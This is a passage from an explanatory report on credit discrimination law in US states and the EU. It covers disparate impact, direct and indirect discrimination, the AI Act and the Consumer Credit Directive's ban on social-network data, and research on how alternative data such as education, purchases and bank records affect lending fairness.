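Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, but not all of these laws clearly cover unintended effects. NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections, including in lending.

New Jersey has some of the most detailed rules. In December 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a regulation on disparate impact that covers home lending, housing, employment and other areas. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports that state officials have said the regulation's provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. The officials have also named credit history and minimum-income requirements as practices the regulation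 covers.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to block the regulation. It says the regulation lets someone challenge a lender's policy using national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without having to show that the gap between groups is large or statistically significant. In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. This would help applicants challenge a model they can't inspect, since only the lender can build and compare alternatives.

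The association argues that the safest way to comply is to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. This objection has some merit if a lender can be liable for a small gap that it cannot close by neutral means. But a lender can often narrow a gap by changing a feature or choosing another model for all applicants, without using anyone's race to decide their application. No court had ruled on the association's claims when Romero reported the suit.

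Massachusetts applied disparate impact to an algorithmic lender in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

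The college default rate could reflect graduates' earnings, which affect repayment, but a lender that uses it also judges applicants by their classmates, and colleges differ in racial make-up. The settlement didn't resolve how much of the rate's value came from each, because no court ruled on the allegations. Massachusetts had relied on its own consumer-protection law as well as the federal credit law, so the change to Regulation B doesn't remove the whole basis for a similar case.

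### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law also distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, but neither requires intent. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected trait, and a lender usually can't justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

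EU directives apply these rules to services such as credit for race, ethnic origin and sex. The EU's general ban on age discrimination covers only employment, so in Europe Ruth would have to base a complaint about age on national law, which often covers more traits. In 2018, Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against the credit company Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man's online credit application. Its scoring system used sex, age, native language and place of residence, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

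The leading European case on a proxy for ethnicity concerned electricity meters. The Bulgarian company CHEZ put its meters at normal height in most places, but in a mostly Roma district it put them about six metres up on poles, where residents couldn't easily read them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that this was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons related to ethnicity. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, but the Court allowed her to rely on the law. A member of group B is in a similar position if her prepaid contract lowers her score because most people with one belong to group A.

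Under these rules, a lender that chooses a feature because it tracks ethnicity discriminates directly. If a model finds the proxy by itself, the lender will usually have to justify the resulting disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues argue that this should also count as direct discrimination when the proxy is inextricably linked to the trait and the model uses that link. Courts have not settled how to apply this test to complex proxies. A lender that keeps a feature after an audit would also have to justify it. Keeping it could be direct discrimination if the lender's reason was related to ethnicity, because the CHEZ ruling also covers practices "maintained" for such a reason.

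The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and lenders that apply even if nobody has complained of discrimination. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, whereas American lenders usually have to estimate race for this purpose.

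A model that meets these requirements can still discriminate unlawfully, because the AI Act doesn't replace the rules on direct and indirect discrimination. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for credit scoring until as late as 2 December 2027. Separate EU rules restrict the use of social-network data in credit decisions.

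## Does keeping such data out of credit decisions help the groups it exposes?

Keeping data that reveal group membership out of credit decisions can protect a group from proxies. It can also lead lenders to reject good borrowers in that group, because lenders often have less information about them to begin with. The evidence for this harm comes mostly from bank, education and employment data. For social-media posts, free text and voice recordings, researchers have mainly measured what the data reveal, and much less often how their use in lending affects applicants.

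### Thin files and wrongful refusals

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined the credit records of 50 million American consumers with data on their mortgages and backgrounds. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default. They could not observe whether refused applicants would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether these applicants kept up with other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

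Credit scores may be less accurate for these groups because the model fits them badly or because their files contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group and giving some groups more weight in training, but neither narrowed the accuracy gap much. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of it. Adding group membership to a model therefore does little for people with thin files.

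An invented example shows how a noisier score leads to more refusals. Suppose borrowers' reliability follows the same bell curve in two groups, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lender approves anyone whose estimated reliability is above 0.5. It sees only a score, which is the true reliability plus random noise with standard deviation σ, so its best estimate pulls the score towards the average:

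estimated reliability = score / (1 + σ²)

If σ is 0.5 in the first group and 1.1 in the second, the lender multiplies scores by 0.8 in the first group and 0.45 in the second. Applicants with a true reliability of 1 deserve a loan in either group, but they get one 77% of the time in the first and 46% in the second.

The noise in this example is 2.2 times as large in the second group, which matches Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority mortgage applicants compared with others. They used a model of lenders' decisions to estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Refusals also perpetuate the problem, because people who are refused loans can't build a record of repaying them.

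Blattner and Nelson didn't test any alternative data. They estimated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone, but a new source of data might improve predictions just as much for people who already have thick credit files.

### Who gains from education and employment data

In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied personal loans made through Upstart, which adds education, job history and some digital-footprint data to credit reports. They compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart developed with the CFPB for regulatory reporting. The traditional model would have refused about 25% of the borrowers with credit scores below 660 whom Upstart funded, and would have charged low-score borrowers more.

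"Invisible primes", people with low credit scores and short credit histories who rarely default, gained the most. About two-thirds of the improvement in AUC came from the extra data and the rest from a more flexible algorithm. The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approves 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject.

The loans also seem to have helped the borrowers. Upstart automatically refused people whose debt-to-income ratio was above 50% and people who had filed for bankruptcy in the past 36 months. Applicants who just qualified under these rules were in better financial health afterwards than similar applicants who just missed out.

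But a lender that adds education data to find reliable young graduates might turn away more people of Ruth's age, because the borrowers whom only the traditional model would have accepted tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college degree. Di Maggio and colleagues found stronger benefits in areas with more minority and foreign-born residents, but this doesn't establish that the minority residents themselves benefited. Upstart supplied the data and employed Carmichael, although the researchers state that their agreement with the company protected their independence.

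### When supermarket purchases narrow the gap

A proxy can make predictions more accurate for the group it exposes. *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions* (Lee and Yang, 2024) studied 30,005 customers, 14% of them women, of a conglomerate that owns a credit-card issuer and a supermarket chain. A model that used income, occupation, number of dependants and credit scores predicted default with an AUC of 0.675 for men and 0.660 for women.

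The researchers then added customers' spending in each of 410 product categories, one at a time. About half of the categories narrowed the gap between the sexes and a quarter widened it. Canned meat narrowed the gap and feminine hygiene products widened it, though the two were similarly good proxies for sex. The direction depended largely on whether the purchases contained more information about women's repayment or men's.

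In one of Lee and Yang's hypothetical examples, heavy spending on cigarettes predicts default among women but not among men. A model that can't tell women from men gives all heavy spenders on cigarettes the same moderate penalty. If other purchases reveal sex, the model can confine the penalty to women, which makes its predictions more accurate for both sexes.

That wouldn't help a woman who smokes and always repays. More accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to more approvals either. Women in the sample defaulted more often than men (9.7% compared with 8.0%), so a more accurate model might refuse more of them. Lee and Yang measured only accuracy, and only for people who already had a card. The accuracy gap between men and women can also narrow because predictions for men get worse. Only 56% of the categories made the model more accurate overall.

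### Bank records and combinations of traits

Open banking lets people share their bank records with other companies. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023) analysed 180 million transactions from up to 100,000 applicants to a British lender. They report "very high predictive accuracy" in inferring protected characteristics from financial behaviour. The lender knew applicants' sex from identity checks, but the researchers identified disability from the same transactions they used to predict it, so high accuracy for disability is less surprising. They also warn that predatory lenders could use such data to find people who can't afford to repay. The study did not test whether the data led to unfair loan decisions.

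In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) tested predicted decisions using 129,457 Spanish loans of up to €700. Their model used application, credit-bureau, bank and device data, but not the traits they were testing. They compared the model's error rates between groups and treated a difference of up to 0.10 as fair. Sex, age, number of children, single parenthood and marital status all passed when tested one at a time.

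The model failed on fairness for some combinations of age with marital status or number of children. Across all borrowers, the difference between people under 25 and older people was 0.006 in favour of the young, but it was 0.151 against the young among married people and 0.121 against them among people with one or two children. These gaps did not show in the overall figure because the model slightly favoured young people who were single or had no children.

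Lower repayment probably explains part of the difference, since only 52% of young married borrowers repaid, compared with about 65% of all borrowers. When a group defaults more often, even a well-calibrated model tends to reject more of the members who would have repaid. The researchers tested combinations only on the model with all the data, so the result doesn't show that a traditional model would have treated young parents better.

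For single traits, they did repeat the test with less data. The table shows the resulting differences in approval rates, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Application and bureau data | With device data added | With bank data added | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | +6.2 | +5.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Under 25 minus older | −2.8 | −3.8 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Single parents minus others | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
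| Divorced minus married | −12.1 | −11.3 | −8.1 | −8.2 |

Keeping the bank data out would have widened the gap between divorced and married applicants by about four points. It would also have turned a small advantage for young applicants into a disadvantage and increased women's advantage over men. Device data made little difference to any of these gaps. The application data already included applicants' email providers, so the model in the first column doesn't rely purely on traditional data.

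### Why these results don't carry over to posts and voices

Facebook likes and voice recordings are less connected with money than bank transactions, purchases, degrees and jobs are, and they reveal race or sex far more clearly than a phone's operating system probably does. The balance of benefit and harm from using them in credit decisions could therefore be worse, though it could be better for some applicants who have a phone and a Facebook profile but no bank account.

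None of the studies of likes, friendships and loan descriptions discussed earlier compared approvals by race or sex with and without the data. The language-model experiments found unequal loan decisions, but on test applications. The closest thing to direct evidence of harm is the consumer advocates' report that Lenddo refused people loans because of their Facebook friends, but it doesn't establish how many people were refused or which groups they came from.

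### Choosing which sources to admit

*Tipping the SCALE* (2021) proposes judging each source of data for mortgage lending by five criteria:

- **Societal values:** whether its use fits general social and ethical norms.
- **Contextual integrity:** whether it makes sense in mortgage lending.
- **Accuracy:** whether it describes the household correctly.
- **Legality:** whether using it would have a disparate impact on protected groups.
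- **Expanded opportunity:** whether it would help more people qualify or borrow more cheaply, without making decisions less accurate.

The paper supports using rent and utility payments, along with bank summaries such as total savings. It advises against using detailed spending records and social-media data, and recommends that Congress bar most non-financial personal data from lending decisions. Its criteria for judging data sources have no fixed weights, and failing one doesn't automatically exclude a source. So two lenders could reach different conclusions about Upstart's education data, which expanded access for some people but might disadvantage older people.

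Many American regulators and industry bodies instead ask whether data have a "nexus", or link, with creditworthiness. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, found that they described the required nexus as "concrete", "sufficient", "obvious", "logical", "close" or "significant". They probably mean much the same thing by these words, but courts might read each one as a different test.

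Kesari and Verstraete's main objection is that a plausible story isn't evidence. In one of their examples, a lender finds that people's choice between Christmas lights and a wreath predicts repayment. Hardly anyone would have guessed this in advance, but someone could easily explain it afterwards, perhaps by income. They want regulators to test whether the data predict repayment, how using the data affects fairness, and how easily applicants can manipulate them. For example, an applicant can change her web browser in minutes but can't quickly earn an advanced degree.

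They still see a role for intuition, because people may reject a predictive feature once they understand why it predicts. They cite a 2025 CFPB rule against medical debt in credit reports, which rested largely on the idea that illness shouldn't ruin someone's finances.

Their criticism is sound, but testing prediction alone would admit the prepaid phone contract from the earlier example, which predicted default only by revealing the borrower's group. Excluding it would depend on the fairness test, which requires group labels. A nexus test might also miss proxies, since a lender could justify using the T-Online address by its users' affluence and overlook its link with age. Outcome tests are therefore the better guide when a lender has reliable group labels. Without them, a presumption like the one in *Tipping the SCALE* is easier to apply, though it will exclude some useful data.

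### The European rule on social networks

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) excludes social networks as a source of information for assessing whether applicants can repay. Lenders must base that assessment on relevant and accurate information about applicants' income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. According to the European Parliament's summary, the information must also be necessary and proportionate to the loan.

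Article 18, as reproduced by the website LawPlayer, adds that social networks "shall not be considered as an external source" for the purpose of the Directive, so lenders can't rely on them for the required assessment. Article 19, also in LawPlayer's copy, bars lenders from processing any social-network data or "special categories" of personal data held in credit databases. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex, age or marital status.

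Neither provision names phone models, typing rhythm or voice recordings. A lender that wanted to use them would have to argue that they are relevant information about an applicant's financial and economic circumstances. That argument would be hard to make for typing rhythm but easier for a record of regular phone top-ups.

EU countries had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Many missed the first deadline. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reported on 1 October that the European Commission had given Portugal and 15 other countries two more months. Spain got the same warning, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

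The new rules apply from 20 November 2026 in Germany, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, and in Austria, according to Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). On 22 November, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reported that implementation still varied between countries. An EU directive generally binds private lenders only through national law, so applicants in countries that are late in implementing it may not yet be able to rely on the ban.

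### What a ban on a source achieves, and what it costs

Banning a data source removes many of a protected attribute's proxies at once, which deleting the attribute does not. A lender that can't use Facebook data loses the likes, the friend lists and every score computed from them, so it doesn't have to decide which ones are proxies. Regulators can check compliance by examining what data the lender uses, without knowing anyone's race or sex.

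How much a ban protects these groups depends on what lenders can still infer from the remaining data. In the earlier example of a hundred independent features, a ban would help noticeably if the banned source supplied ninety of them, but hardly at all if it supplied twenty. A ban on social-network data would still leave lenders with revealing bank records, such as Ruth's pension payments.

The harm from banning a data source depends partly on whether the lender would approve a typical applicant without it. Suppose 1,000 people have no other records, and 15% of them would default. With the banned data, the lender could have separated them into 600 people with an 8% default rate and 400 with a 25.5% rate.

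| | Lender accepts risks up to 10% | Lender accepts risks up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the source | Refuses all 1,000 | Approves all 1,000 |
| With the source | Approves the safer 600 | Approves the safer 600 |

With the stricter limit, the ban prevents 552 people from getting loans that they would have repaid. With the looser one, it lets 400 more people get loans, 298 of whom repay. Applicants with no records probably face the stricter limit more often, because lenders tend to refuse people they can't score.

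Ruth, whose bank records are enough to get her the loan, would lose nothing from a ban on phone and social-media data, but a Nigerian kiosk trader who deals only in cash might have no other data to show a lender. The European ban on social-network data probably does applicants little harm, since most European adults have bank accounts and very few lenders anywhere report using social media.

Allowing the extra data only for a "Second Look" after a refusal would reduce the harm from excluding it. With the stricter limit in the example, the safer 600 would get their loans, and nobody would lose one because of the extra data. A proxy could still determine which refusals the lender reverses, so some groups might benefit more than others. The Directive's sentence on social networks contains no such exception, so a European lender can't use Facebook data even to reverse a refusal.
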